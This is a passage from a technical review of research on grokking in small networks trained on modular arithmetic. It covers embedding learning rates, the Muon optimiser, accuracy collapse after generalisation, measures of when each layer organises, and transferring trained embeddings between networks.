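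The group did not tune ordinary Adam's learning rate for comparison either. They wrote that aggressive tuning of learning rates and batch sizes can suppress or delay grokking, and that they deliberately chose settings in which it occurs. This makes sense for studying grokking, but Adam-LR may therefore have beaten a poorly tuned baseline.

Raising the learning rate of the whole network can make generalisation come much earlier. In *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, Wang (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with AdamW. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut the mean time to 95% validation accuracy from 6,750 steps to 838. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) covers 108 runs at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01 and reports that grokking on addition was nearly instantaneous at 0.003 and above.

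At Wang's highest learning rate, the networks reached 95% accuracy sooner, but their accuracy kept dropping back. They did not stay above 95% until step 7,769 on average, slightly later than at the lowest rate. One remedy is to raise the learning rate and then lower it. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), a transformer trained this way quickly reached perfect validation accuracy and kept it for a million steps. That experiment controlled the effective learning rate, which is the size of the updates relative to the weights.

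Tuning the global learning rate would give a fairer baseline for Adam-LR, but it would not isolate the embedding's effect, because a higher global rate also speeds up the embedding. A better test would multiply the learning rate of E, W or the readout by ten in separate runs from the same starting weights. If slow embeddings cause the delay, only raising E's rate should shorten it. Raising either of the other rates might lengthen it, since Liu and colleagues linked fast decoders to memorisation. Another run would raise the embedding's learning rate but keep its decay per step unchanged.

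Salah and Yevick compared layers by changing their starting weights instead of their learning rates. When they drew only the embedding's weights from a distribution centred on 0.2 instead of zero, the network fit its training data sooner and generalised later. Both effects were larger when they shifted the other layers' weights instead. This suggests that the later layers matter at least as much, but the same shift may be much more disruptive to layers whose weights normally start close to zero.

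### Speeding up the hidden matrices

Training with the Muon optimiser comes close to the missing experiment, because Muon changes how the hidden matrices learn and normally leaves the embedding to AdamW. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan recommends AdamW for embeddings, readouts and individual parameters such as biases. PyTorch's documentation describes a similar division. The split is a convention, and *AF-Muon* (2026) proposes replacing AdamW with other rules for these parameters.

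For each hidden matrix, Muon keeps a running total B of past gradients. Any such matrix can be written as B = PΣQᵀ, where P and Q contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each of them, the singular values. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

W ← W − η*s*PQᵀ

Here *s* is a scale that depends on the matrix's shape. If B has strengths of 10 and 0.1 in two directions, gradient descent with momentum moves W 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves it equally far in both. In practice, Muon approximates PQᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication, usually in five rounds.

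Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW on small tasks, mostly arithmetic modulo 97. The mean time to reach 95% validation accuracy was 153 epochs with AdamW and 103 with Muon. They averaged over all the tasks and three versions of the softmax function, and did not report when the networks fit their training data, so the change in the delay between fitting and generalising is unknown. They also gave no learning rates, and the result could partly reflect better tuning of one optimiser.

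They suggested several reasons for the improvement, including that Muon adjusts each update to the layer's shape so that all layers learn at the right pace. Wang tested this by removing parts of Muon. In every run, AdamW trained the embedding and the readout. The times are in steps, averaged over five runs.

| Rule for the hidden matrices | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% from |
|---|---|---|
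| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Muon without the shape scale | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Muon without equal strengths | 3,088 | 4,932 |

Removing the shape scale did no harm, so the benefit came from equalising the strengths. However, Muon did not always beat AdamW. At a learning rate of 0.003, AdamW reached 95% slightly sooner. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps and AdamW took 5,850, and one of Muon's five runs failed. Wang blamed the shape scale and wrote that the versions without it beat AdamW on subtraction, but the version with the usual five rounds was slower than AdamW, at 6,230 steps. Only a version with a single round was faster, at 5,040 steps, and it often lost its accuracy again in the addition experiments.

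Wang also checked whether the optimisers moved the embedding by different amounts. The distance between the starting and final embeddings was 99.4% to 99.8% of the starting embedding's size with every optimiser. This is only limited evidence that Muon's benefit doesn't come from moving the embedding further, because the measure is not very sensitive. If weight decay erases a large random embedding and leaves a much smaller trained one, the result will be close to 100% whatever the network has learned. The measure also doesn't show how quickly the embedding moved.

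The trained embeddings did differ in structure. With AdamW they were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied, while with Muon they were spread almost evenly over all of them. A network can therefore generalise without first concentrating its embedding on a few frequencies.

*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) reports a larger effect from changing how the hidden matrices are updated. It compares Muon with a variant that also uses information about the curvature of the loss, on a transformer whose embedding is also its readout. AdamW updated this shared embedding with the same settings in both cases. On addition modulo 103, the Muon network fit its training data at step 66 and reached 99% validation accuracy at step 2,320. The variant reached 99% at step 290, one eighth as many steps. That is a large difference, although each method was run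 only once.

In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, using full batches. The embedding's learning rate was 0.001 in all the runs in the table below. The two middle columns give ηλ, the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes at each step.

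| Set-up | Embedding decay per step | Hidden decay per step | Steps to 95% validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 52,500 (one run) |
| AdamW, λ = 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8,300 (median of five) |
| Muon | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5,400 (median of five) |

The first and last set-ups treat the embedding the same way, but the Muon networks generalised almost ten times sooner. Much of this difference may come from weight decay, since AdamW with stronger decay came close to Muon. The Muon networks still generalised soonest, though their embeddings decayed only a third as fast as those in the middle row. With either optimiser, networks that generalised fit their training data within 200 to 800 steps, so nearly all the difference was in how long they then took to generalise.

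The comparison somewhat favours Muon, because Janati and colleagues used Muon's fastest settings but limited AdamW to the fastest settings that had kept their accuracy in a first test. The readout also had a lower learning rate in the Muon runs.

These results show that the delay can change greatly while the embedding's learning rate stays the same. The embedding may still matter, because its gradient passes through the later weights, and better hidden matrices could therefore lead to a useful arrangement of the embedding sooner. Muon also changes the direction of the updates, so using it is not equivalent to raising the learning rate of W.

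### Losing accuracy after generalising

Janati and colleagues mainly studied what happens after a network generalises. All nine of their Muon configurations later lost accuracy, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that had generalised. In one run, validation accuracy fell from 100% to 19% within ten steps, then returned to 99.9% within 300.

To prevent this, they froze the embeddings and the readout about 2,000 steps after the network generalised, while Muon continued to train the hidden matrices. None of the 4,519 evaluations over five runs fell below 95%. In a separate comparison, 18 of 936 evaluations fell below 95%, with a low of 83%, when they froze only the readout, and freezing the embeddings as well removed those failures.

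In the main set-up, the update to the readout was usually the immediate cause of the collapse. For five failures, Janati and colleagues combined the weights from just before and just after the harmful update. Validation accuracy stayed at 91% or higher when they kept the old readout and updated the other weights, but fell to between 1% and 66% with the full update. The hidden vectors had developed a very large component that was the same for every input, so a small change to the readout shifted the scores for all inputs at once. Rounding errors in the loss calculation contributed, and a more accurate calculation prevented such collapses in all five networks up to step 100,000.

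In a different architecture, the embeddings caused the loss of accuracy. When the group added a normalisation step and used the accurate calculation from the start, all four new networks collapsed. Putting back the old embeddings, while keeping the new values of all other weights, returned validation accuracy to between 98% and 100%.

The freezing results show that continued updates to the embedding can harm a network that already has the right solution. A higher embedding learning rate makes these updates larger, so a full test of Adam-LR would have to continue long after validation accuracy first rises. The results do not show what caused the delay in generalisation, because the freezing began after the networks had generalised.

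### Separate learning rates in language models

Researchers who train language models also give embeddings their own learning rates, and they compare them more thoroughly. But they aim to train large models efficiently, and they measure loss and stability instead of grokking.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) studies how learning rates should change as models become wider. A hidden unit adds up inputs from every unit in the layer before it, so its learning rate has to fall in proportion to the width to keep its output from changing too much. Looking up an embedding involves no such sum, so if the embedding's learning rate falls with the others, the embedding learns too slowly in wide models.

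Kalra and Barkeshli compared this standard approach with maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules that keeps the embedding's learning rate constant. The two approaches differ in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations on GPT-style models, tuning the global learning rate and weight decay each time. Raising the embedding's learning rate alone matched the full set of rules and removed most of the instability. Raising the learning rate of the normalisation layers made training less stable, and changing the readout's starting size made little difference. They ran each configuration only once.

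The effect was strongest early in training. Lowering the embedding's learning rate partway through raised the final loss by about 0.1 to 0.2, with larger increases for earlier changes. Freezing the embedding from the start also hurt performance. The later weights may have been unable to compensate because language models, unlike many arithmetic networks, usually have far more tokens than embedding dimensions.

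Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, examined how the best ratio depends on the number of tokens, *m*. They analysed one training step of a simple model that multiplies E by W, using a version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Updating the embedding changes the output by an amount proportional to

η_E σ_W √(*d* + 2*d*(*d* − 1)/(π*m*))

where *d* is the embedding dimension and σ_W is the starting size of the entries of W. If *m* is much smaller than *d*, the second term dominates and the change grows in proportion to *d*. If *m* is much larger, the change grows only as √*d*. For common tokens, the effect of updating W grows in proportion to *d* in both cases. Using the starting sizes that worked best in their experiments, they concluded that *c* should grow as √*d* in models with large vocabularies.

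The rule was tested on a model with a billion parameters and a width of 2,048, trained on 1.75 trillion tokens. An embedding learning rate about 45 times that of the other weights gave better predictions throughout training than equal rates did. Larger ratios added little improvement.

AlquBoj and colleagues used 128-dimensional embeddings, for which √*d* is about 11, close to their ratio of 10. This may be a coincidence, because the rule describes how the best ratio grows with *d*, not its exact value. The rule also assumes far more tokens than dimensions, and their network had only 99 tokens.

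## Do the later weights settle before the embeddings do?

If a slow embedding causes the delay, the later weights should settle first, and the embedding should keep changing until validation accuracy rises. AlquBoj and colleagues saw signs of this order in the curvature of the loss, but not in the rank of the matrices. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that the layers before the readout start to improve before validation accuracy rises. Structure in the embedding appears slightly before that rise in some measurements and at the same time in others.

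### Curvature and rank

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian H. The curvature along a direction *v* of length 1 is *v*ᵀH*v*, and its highest value is the top eigenvalue of H. Near a minimum, plain gradient descent becomes unstable if the learning rate is more than 2 divided by this eigenvalue.

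AlquBoj and colleagues tracked the top eigenvalue of the Hessian for E and for W during training. W has about 262,000 entries in their network, so its Hessian would have nearly 70 billion entries. They avoided building it by using the power method, which starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the direction of highest curvature, until that direction dominates.

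They also tracked the rank of each matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. With ordinary Adam, they found the following:

| | Top eigenvalue | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| W | Starts to fall when training accuracy reaches 100% | Falls early, levels off, then falls again as the network generalises |
| E | Falls as validation accuracy rises | Stays almost constant |

The group concluded from the eigenvalues that W drives early progress and E then fine-tunes generalisation. The rank measurements do not fit this conclusion well, because the last large change in W's rank comes just as the network generalises, while E's rank barely changes.

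Neither measurement shows directly whether a matrix has settled. In the two-number model from earlier, with loss ½(*ew* − 1)², the curvature is *w*² for the embedding *e* and *e*² for the weight *w*. If *e* is 2 and *w* is 0.1, the curvature is 0.01 for *e* and 4 for *w*. Each number's curvature depends on the size of the other, so a large embedding makes the loss curve sharply as W changes. This could explain why the group found much smaller eigenvalues for E than for W. They attributed the gap to differences in dimension and update frequency.

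Curvature also falls as a network becomes confident. With two possible answers and a probability *q* for the right one, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in scores is *q*(1 − *q*), which drops from 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *q* = 0.99. A network becomes confident about its training examples around when it gets them all right, so W's eigenvalue could start to fall then even if W were still changing. Confidence should also lower E's eigenvalue, but growth in W tends to raise it. In the two-number model, *w* grows from 0.1 to 0.49 while the model fits its example, which multiplies the embedding's curvature by 24. E's eigenvalue could therefore fall later than W's for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

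Rank also counts weak directions as much as strong ones. A matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 87 of 0.01 has a rank of 97, although almost all of its magnitude lies along ten directions. An embedding could therefore form five circles without any change in rank. The group's own Fourier analysis found clear peaks in the trained embeddings for addition, so E had reorganised even though its rank barely changed.

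Better measurements of timing would not show what causes generalisation. When W's last drop in rank coincides with generalisation, the drop may have caused the improvement, W may have been adapting to a better embedding, or weight decay may have been simplifying both matrices at once. With the faster embedding of Adam-LR, the ranks kept changing after the network had generalised, so they are not a reliable sign of when generalisation happens. A more informative experiment would freeze either E or W once the network fits its training data and train everything else as usual. If generalisation needs further changes in E but not in W, only freezing E should prevent or delay it.

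### An encoder that improves gradually

Chou and colleagues divided the network at a different point. They treated everything before the readout as an encoder φ, so the scores for an input *x* are

scores = Uφ(*x*)

They trained an ordinary feedforward network and a transformer on each of three tasks, with three random seeds each:

- addition modulo 113
- combining two permutations of five objects, which has 120 possible answers
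- sparse parity, in which the network receives 40 values of +1 or −1 and has to find the product of three of them without knowing which three matter

Their main measure, the critical dimension, describes how well the encoder separates the answers. For each answer, they collected the encoder's output vectors for inputs with that answer into a cloud of points. They then considered what happens when two clouds are projected onto a random subspace with *n* dimensions. If P(*n*) is the chance that a flat boundary can still separate them, the critical dimension is

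N_crit = Σₙ (1 − P(*n*))

This is roughly the number of dimensions at which the chance reaches one half, and a lower value is better. The measure is stricter than a test of whether some boundary exists, because a boundary can perfectly separate two wide, flat clouds lying face to face even if they overlap in most random projections.

The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. On training examples, about 20% to 80% of the total fall came before the onset of generalisation, depending on the task and the network. On validation examples, the range was about 5% to 50%. Chou and colleagues define the onset as the point where validation accuracy passes 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity, where guessing already gives 50%. The encoder had therefore started to improve before validation accuracy rose much.

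These percentages include the period when the network was still fitting its training data, so the share of the improvement that took place during the delay is smaller. The figures for training examples are hard to interpret, because an encoder can pull together training pairs with the same answer by memorising them. The validation figures are better evidence of useful structure. At the low end of their range, nearly all the improvement came after the onset.

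The improvement also took different forms, with the centres of the clouds coming to point in more similar directions in the feedforward networks and less similar directions in the transformers. Someone relying on a single geometric measure might therefore see progress in one kind of network and decline in the other.

### Does the readout learn faster than the encoder?

Chou and colleagues argue that the readout adapts to the training examples before the encoder has features that work for new ones. To support this, they measured how well the encoder's outputs match the labels. For examples *i* and *j*, the last-layer version of the neural tangent kernel is the dot product of their encoder outputs:

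K*ᵢⱼ* = φ(*xᵢ*) · φ(*xⱼ*)

The kernel aligns well with the labels when examples with the same answer have similar vectors and examples with different answers do not. This affects how quickly a readout can learn. Suppose that the encoder is fixed, the loss is half the average squared error, and a new readout starts from zero. Under gradient flow, its loss on *n* examples first falls at a rate of

(1/*n*²) × the sum of K*ᵢⱼ* over all *i* and *j* with the same answer

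The group's alignment score is a centred and rescaled version of this sum, so the overall size of the vectors does not affect it.

Chou and colleagues calculated the score separately for training and validation examples. The training score typically exceeded the validation score by the most after the network reached full training accuracy but before it began to generalise, and the two scores converged as validation accuracy rose. The gap was much smaller in networks set up to generalise without a delay. The researchers concluded that the readout's direction of learning favours the training examples during the delay.

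However, the kernel depends only on the encoder's outputs, not on the readout weights, so the difference in scores shows that the encoder organises training examples better than new ones. Any readout trained on such features would perform better on the training examples, but this doesn't show that the readout was ahead of the encoder. The comparison networks also differed in several ways. For the feedforward network on addition, the version without a delay had an effective learning rate 20 times as high, smaller starting weights in the readout, and 60% of the pairs for training instead of 50%.

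The group separates the encoder from the readout more directly with a linear probe, which is a new readout trained on the encoder's frozen outputs, in this case with strong weight decay. If the probe does much better on validation examples than the network's readout, the encoder has useful features that the network's readout is not using. If both do badly, the encoder is the more likely problem.

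None of these measures isolates the embedding. In the feedforward network for addition, the encoder contains the embedding and two further matrices, and any of them could account for the falling critical dimension. In the feedforward network for permutations, the encoder and the readout share the embedding table. The feedforward network for sparse parity has no embedding table because it receives its 40 values directly as numbers. Chou and colleagues leave measuring the intermediate layers to future work.

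### From lazy to rich training

The critical dimension was meant to test an influential explanation of grokking. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* divides training into two phases. In the lazy phase, the weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the network behaves like a linear approximation of itself:

f(*x*; θ) ≈ f(*x*; θ₀) + ∇f(*x*; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

In the lazy phase, the gradients at θ₀ act as fixed features, and training changes only the weight given to each one. In the rich phase, the features also change. According to the paper, grokking arises when three conditions hold: the initial features suit the task poorly, the network starts in the lazy phase, and the training set is large enough to allow generalisation but not so large that training and validation loss fall together.

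*Position* (2025) builds on this explanation by treating grokking as the result of poor initialisation, with initial weights too large relative to the outputs the network has to produce. Smaller initial weights, larger targets or a smaller output scale all reduce this ratio. The paper cites experiments in which methods that take a network out of the lazy phase also remove the delay.

Chou and colleagues found that the critical dimension fell gradually, which counts against the strict view that features do not change at all in the lazy phase. On that view, the critical dimension would stay level until the onset of generalisation and then drop. They also note that an earlier group had found changes in the kernel before the onset.

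Less strict versions of this explanation can accommodate the result. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a network that quickly approaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through weights that all fit the training data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* likewise describes features as reorganising much more slowly than the network initially fits the data. A slow drift could improve the encoder for a long time before the network's most likely answer changes for many validation examples. The disagreement is then about how slowly the features change, which brings the explanation closer to the 2022 theory of a race between the decoder and the representations.

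### A different kind of delay on MNIST

The encoder does not always improve steadily when generalisation is delayed. Chou and colleagues repeated a well-known MNIST example from *Omnigrok*, multiplying the starting weights by six and training on only 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs.

In this case the encoder got worse before the network generalised. The linear probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, both signs of poorer features. The gap between training and validation accuracy was also much larger for the network's own readout than for the probe, which suggests the readout had overfitted. When the group used normal starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and these warning signs disappeared. They called the original example spurious grokking, because the late rise in accuracy came from damaged features and a badly fitted readout rather than steadily improving features.

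Validation accuracy ended at only about 80%, which Chou and colleagues compare with nearly 98% for a support vector machine, a standard older classifier. The comparison is probably too harsh, because support vector machines usually need far more than 1,000 images to reach that accuracy. The paper's measurements still show that similar accuracy curves can have different causes in different runs. The MNIST network has no embedding table, so its delay is little evidence about embeddings in arithmetic tasks.

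### The argument that the readout comes first

Muşat's 2024 work on addition modulo 17 contains an earlier version of the idea that later layers shape the embedding. In the model, each number has a two-dimensional embedding, and the network adds the embeddings of the two input numbers and passes the sum to a hidden layer. Weight decay keeps the hidden layer's weights and biases small, so the direction of each unit's weights is the main thing left for training to adjust. A unit is most useful when its weights point towards the embedding sums it has to recognise. This creates the lining-up force that produced circles in Muşat's simulations.

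Muşat trained 100 networks at each of several strengths of weight decay. The number that formed circles ranged from 0 to 18, and Muşat concluded that weight decay is crucial to producing them. At the setting with the most circles, networks with circles averaged 60% validation accuracy, compared with 47% for the others. In this account the embeddings and the later layers develop together, and Muşat did not measure which settles first.

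Hu Tan, Kuo Gai and Shihua Zhang made the order more explicit in *Beyond Neural Collapse*. They argue that the readout settles into a few directions first and then forces the embeddings into a matching space. The argument starts with the gradient of the loss. If **h** is the vector that enters the readout, **p** lists the predicted probabilities, and **y** has a 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere, then

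∂L/∂**h** = Uᵀ(**p** − **y**)

This gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of U. If all those rows lie in one plane, the gradient lies in that plane too. The paper then assumes that the layers between the embedding and the readout act like a single fixed matrix A applied to the sum of the two embeddings:

**h** ≈ A(**e***ᵢ* + **e***ⱼ*)

By the chain rule, the gradient for either embedding is

∂L/∂**e***ᵢ* = AᵀUᵀ(**p** − **y**)

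Every number's embedding therefore receives gradients in the same two-dimensional plane. Any part of an embedding at right angles to the plane receives no gradient from the data, so weight decay shrinks it by a fraction ηλ per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that part falls to 1% of its original size in about 4,600 steps.

The paper then finds the best arrangement of the embeddings within the plane. Two vectors of equal length have a sum that points halfway between them. The loss is lowest when this direction matches the direction of the right answer in the readout. The paper uses a Fourier transform to conclude that the best embeddings are equally spaced around a circle.

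### Problems with the argument

Even if every assumption holds, removing the extra part of the embedding cannot explain late generalisation. This part is at right angles to the plane, so UA multiplied by it gives zero. It therefore has no effect on any answer, and shrinking it cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. In this model, generalisation has to come from changes inside the plane, and the argument gives no waiting time for those changes.

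The assumption about A is also too simple for a network that has solved modular addition. Take any two answers, *c* and *c*′, and let g(*a*) be the amount by which the number *a* raises the score of *c* relative to *c*′. If **h** is just a sum and the readout is linear, the pair (*a*, *b*) favours *c* by g(*a*) + g(*b*). This must be positive for every pair whose answer is *c*. Across those pairs, each number appears once in the first position and once in the second, so adding them up gives

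2 × Σg(*a*) > 0

The same calculation for the pairs with answer *c*′ gives

2 × Σg(*a*) < 0

They cannot both be true, and a constant bias doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both sums. The nonlinearity therefore has to act differently on different pairs, for example by switching on different hidden units. Then A varies from pair to pair, and the gradients for one number can span more than two dimensions.

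The paper's circular solution points in the wrong direction for some pairs of numbers. With *p* = 5, its formula places the number *i* at 144° × *i* and the answer *k* at 72° × *k*. The numbers 3 and 4 are at 72° and 216°, and the sum of their vectors points to 144°, the position of the right answer, 2. But 1 and 3 are at 144° and 72°, so the sum of their vectors points to 108°, directly opposite the right answer, 4, at 288°. The derivation doesn't account for this reversal, which affects two fifths of the pairs when *p* = 5. A working network can correct it with a nonlinear step, as in the Pizza algorithm.

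The assumption that the readout occupies a single plane is less of a problem. With five frequencies, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding's gradients would lie in about ten dimensions instead of two, but they would still depend on the readout.

### Which layer actually moves first?

The paper does not derive its claim that the readout organises first, and the argument above begins only after the readout has settled into a plane. To explain why the readout would settle that way, the paper compares a circle with the arrangement predicted by neural collapse, a theory in which a trained classifier spreads its K answers as far apart as possible in K − 1 dimensions. For 97 answers in a typical case, the circle's loss is about 0.24 higher, but its singular values add up to only 14, compared with 97 for the other arrangement. When a penalty on that sum is added to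 the loss, the circle has the lower total once the penalty's strength exceeds about 0.003.

This comparison describes where training should end, but not which layer settles first. The readout cannot find the right order of the answers by itself. In the paper's analysis of the readout alone, every ordering of equally spaced answers has the same loss. Information about which answers belong next to each other can reach the readout only through the earlier layers, so those layers must already contain some useful structure.

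The paper does not measure the order either. Its plots show the final embeddings and readout of a network trained on addition modulo 97, both arranged in circles. It relies on earlier work for the timing, including the 2022 theory, Muşat's model, and AlquBoj and colleagues' account of slow embeddings. The Fourier measurements by Nanda and colleagues are more direct, but they showed both ends of the network becoming organised during the same period. A closer test would compare the rows of E and U at every checkpoint, since in most of these networks both have one row per number and the same measure of circular structure can be applied to each.

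In a companion paper, *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) gave a reason why the readout would learn faster than the embeddings. The gradient of U is (**p** − **y**)**h**ᵀ, whereas the gradient of an embedding also passes through U and any matrices in between. If those matrices are small and **h** is not, the readout gets the larger gradient. Like the argument from bilinear coupling, this one applies mainly to plain gradient descent and much less to Adam.

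The paper also compares two times, which it calls clocks. The classifier clock stops when the training loss falls below a target ε. If the lead of the right answer's score over every wrong one is at least γ₀ at time *t*₀ and grows by at least ν per unit of time, then with K answers this happens no later than

*t*₀ + (1/ν) ln((K − 1)e^(−γ₀)/ε)

For example, with 97 answers and a lead that starts at zero and grows by 0.01 per step, the loss falls below 0.01 within 917 steps and below 0.0001 within 1,377. The representation clock stops when the network's overall mapping is simple enough, such as when its weak singular values are close to zero. Under the paper's assumptions, the time this takes grows as a power of the precision required. If it grew in direct proportion, 100 times the precision would take 100 times as long.

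The difference between the clocks clearly explains why fitting would finish before simplification. But in the theory, both clocks measure the end-to-end matrix, the product of all the layers, and not the readout and the embedding separately. There could therefore be a long gap between fitting and simplification even if every layer changed at the same pace. Tan and colleagues prove these results only for linear networks, and extend them to ReLU networks if each training example keeps the same hidden units switched on. They do not prove that training reaches such a state. Their opening experiment shows the training and validation loss for addition modulo 113 at five strengths of weight decay, which illustrates the delay but not the order in which the layers change.

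### Bands and loops in the embedding

Other researchers have measured structure in the embedding table directly. Salah and Yevick calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of rows, which is the cosine of the angle between them. If the numbers lie on a circle of frequency *w*, the similarity of *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*))

If the embeddings lie on one circle, the similarity between two of them is a cosine that depends only on the difference between their numbers, so a grid of all the similarities shows bands parallel to the diagonal. With several circles, the similarity is a weighted average of such cosines, which still produces bands.

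Salah and Yevick published the grids for four moments in the training of their network on addition modulo 53:

| Epoch | Accuracy | Similarity between embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Untrained | No pattern |
| 300 | Training accuracy reaches its maximum | Faint bands appear |
| 450 | Validation accuracy starts to rise | Bands become clearer |
| 1,200 | Network has generalised | Regular bands throughout |

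The bands appeared about 150 epochs before validation accuracy began to rise. This suggests that the embedding had started to organise by the time the network fit its training data, and continued to do so through the delay. The 150-epoch figure is approximate because it comes from comparing a few snapshots by eye.

Another measure from the same study, the distribution of values in the embedding table, changed ahead of validation accuracy less consistently. In the normal run, the values separated into two groups, around −0.4 and +0.4, at about the time validation accuracy rose. When all the starting weights were between 0.4 and 0.8, the two groups had formed by epoch 1,650, before accuracy rose. Salah and Yevick propose using both measures to predict grokking, but how far in advance the embedding values can predict it appears to vary between runs.

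Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, looked for loops instead. They treated each row of the embedding as a point and used persistent homology, which connects all points within a certain distance and tracks what happens as that distance grows. A ring of points first joins into a loop, which later fills in as more distant points connect. The loop's persistence is the distance at which it fills in minus the distance at which it forms. For five evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop forms at 1.18 and fills in at 1.90, so its persistence is about 0.73. Randomly scattered points usually produce only loops with low persistence.

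They trained a two-layer transformer and a feedforward network with three hidden layers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, using five random seeds for each setting. For the transformer with modulus 197, the persistence of the strongest loop in the embedding stayed near 0.08 while the network memorised, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it generalised. The rise came at around 15,000 to 20,000 steps with 30% of the pairs used for training, and at around 35,000 to 45,000 steps with 20%. In both cases, persistence moved with validation accuracy and did not clearly lead it.

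Loops in the later layers strengthened at about the same time as those in the embedding. As the feedforward network with modulus 197 generalised, the strongest loop in the embedding rose from about 0.08 to around 0.3, and the strongest loop in the third hidden layer rose to between 0.4 and 0.5. Neither the embedding nor the later layers clearly changed first. Tang and colleagues saved the weights only every 500 steps, so they could have missed a short lead, and averaging over seeds would make it even harder to detect.

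To check whether long training alone could produce the loops, they also shuffled some of the training labels, which makes the rule harder to learn but still allows memorisation. The transformer generalised late when they shuffled up to 10% of the labels, and the loops strengthened as it did. With 20% or more, it failed to generalise within 60,000 steps and the loop signal disappeared. The loops therefore seem to accompany generalisation rather than memorisation, but the experiment does not show whether they cause generalisation.

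Persistent homology may also detect a circle long after it starts to form. Suppose that each embedding combines a position on a circle of radius *r* with a random part of length *s* in many other dimensions. The random parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so they add about 2*s*² to the squared distance between any two numbers. For a densely filled circle, the loop forms at a distance of about √2 × *s* and fills in at √(2*s*² + 3*r*²). If the rows are then rescaled to length 1, the persistence is as follows:

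| Circle's share of the squared length | Persistence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

A circle that makes up only 10% of the embeddings' squared length would be hard to distinguish from random scatter, although the later layers could already be using it. As the random part shrinks, the circle would become visible and look new, even if it had existed for a long time. Measurements of the network's output can detect such a circle sooner. Nanda and colleagues did this by keeping only the frequencies that the network uses at the end of training.

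## Does a trained embedding remove the delay, or would other trained layers do as well?

Xu and colleagues almost eliminated the delay on modular addition by starting a network with an embedding that a smaller network had learned, but they transferred only embeddings. In *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, Jia (2026) transferred the embedding, the internal layers and the readout separately and in combination. In a one-layer transformer, a trained readout brought generalisation forward more than a trained embedding did. In a two-layer transformer, leaving out the trained embedding removed almost all of the benefit.

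### Borrowing an embedding from a smaller network

Xu and colleagues call their method GrokTransfer. It has two stages:

1. Train a small network on the task until it does reasonably well on validation examples, and keep its embedding matrix, A.
2. Give the larger network the embedding AB, where B is a random matrix that expands the short rows of A to the length the larger network needs. Then train the whole network, including A and B.

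For addition and multiplication modulo 113, the small network had four-dimensional embeddings and 16 hidden units. The matrix A therefore had 113 rows and four columns, enough for two circles. The larger network had 128-dimensional embeddings and hidden layers of 512 units. Both networks trained on the same 25% of the pairs, so the method needed no extra data.

With the transferred embedding, the larger network's validation accuracy rose steadily on both tasks, with almost none of the usual sharp late jump, and ended above the small network's. Xu and colleagues chose settings separately for training with and without transfer, keeping those that reached 99% validation accuracy soonest. On addition, the best learning rate was 0.001 with transfer and 0.1 without it, so the two runs differ in more than their starting embeddings.

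They got a similar result on sparse parity, where they transferred the first weight matrix because the small network had no embedding table. The small network generalised late, and they stopped training it at 70% validation accuracy. The larger network that received its first weight matrix improved without a delay.

For addition, the group saved the small network's embedding at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000, and trained a larger network from each one for 10,000 epochs. The higher the small network's validation accuracy at the time of saving, the better the larger network did. Only embeddings from a small network that had already grokked gave nearly perfect accuracy with little delay. The early embeddings also had four dimensions, so low dimensionality alone does not explain the benefit.

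Part of the delay therefore occurs while training the small network, where each step takes much less computation. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues took the embedding from a small feedforward network when it first reached 30% validation accuracy and used it in an eight-layer transformer. Training took 2.8 seconds for the small network and 71.1 seconds for the transformer, about 74 seconds in total, compared with 393 seconds for the same transformer trained from scratch. These times do not include the search for good settings.

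They also compared GrokTransfer with GrokFast, which amplifies the slowly changing part of each gradient. In a two-layer transformer, the gap between reaching 95% training accuracy and 95% validation accuracy was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with GrokFast. The 46 epochs do not include training the small network.

### When one training step is enough

Xu and colleagues proved that transfer can remove the delay completely on a simpler task. Each example is a list of D numbers. The first two are each 1 or −1, and the rest are noise, each ε or −ε. The label is the product of the first two numbers, which makes the task a version of the XOR problem, a standard example of a rule that no linear classifier can learn.

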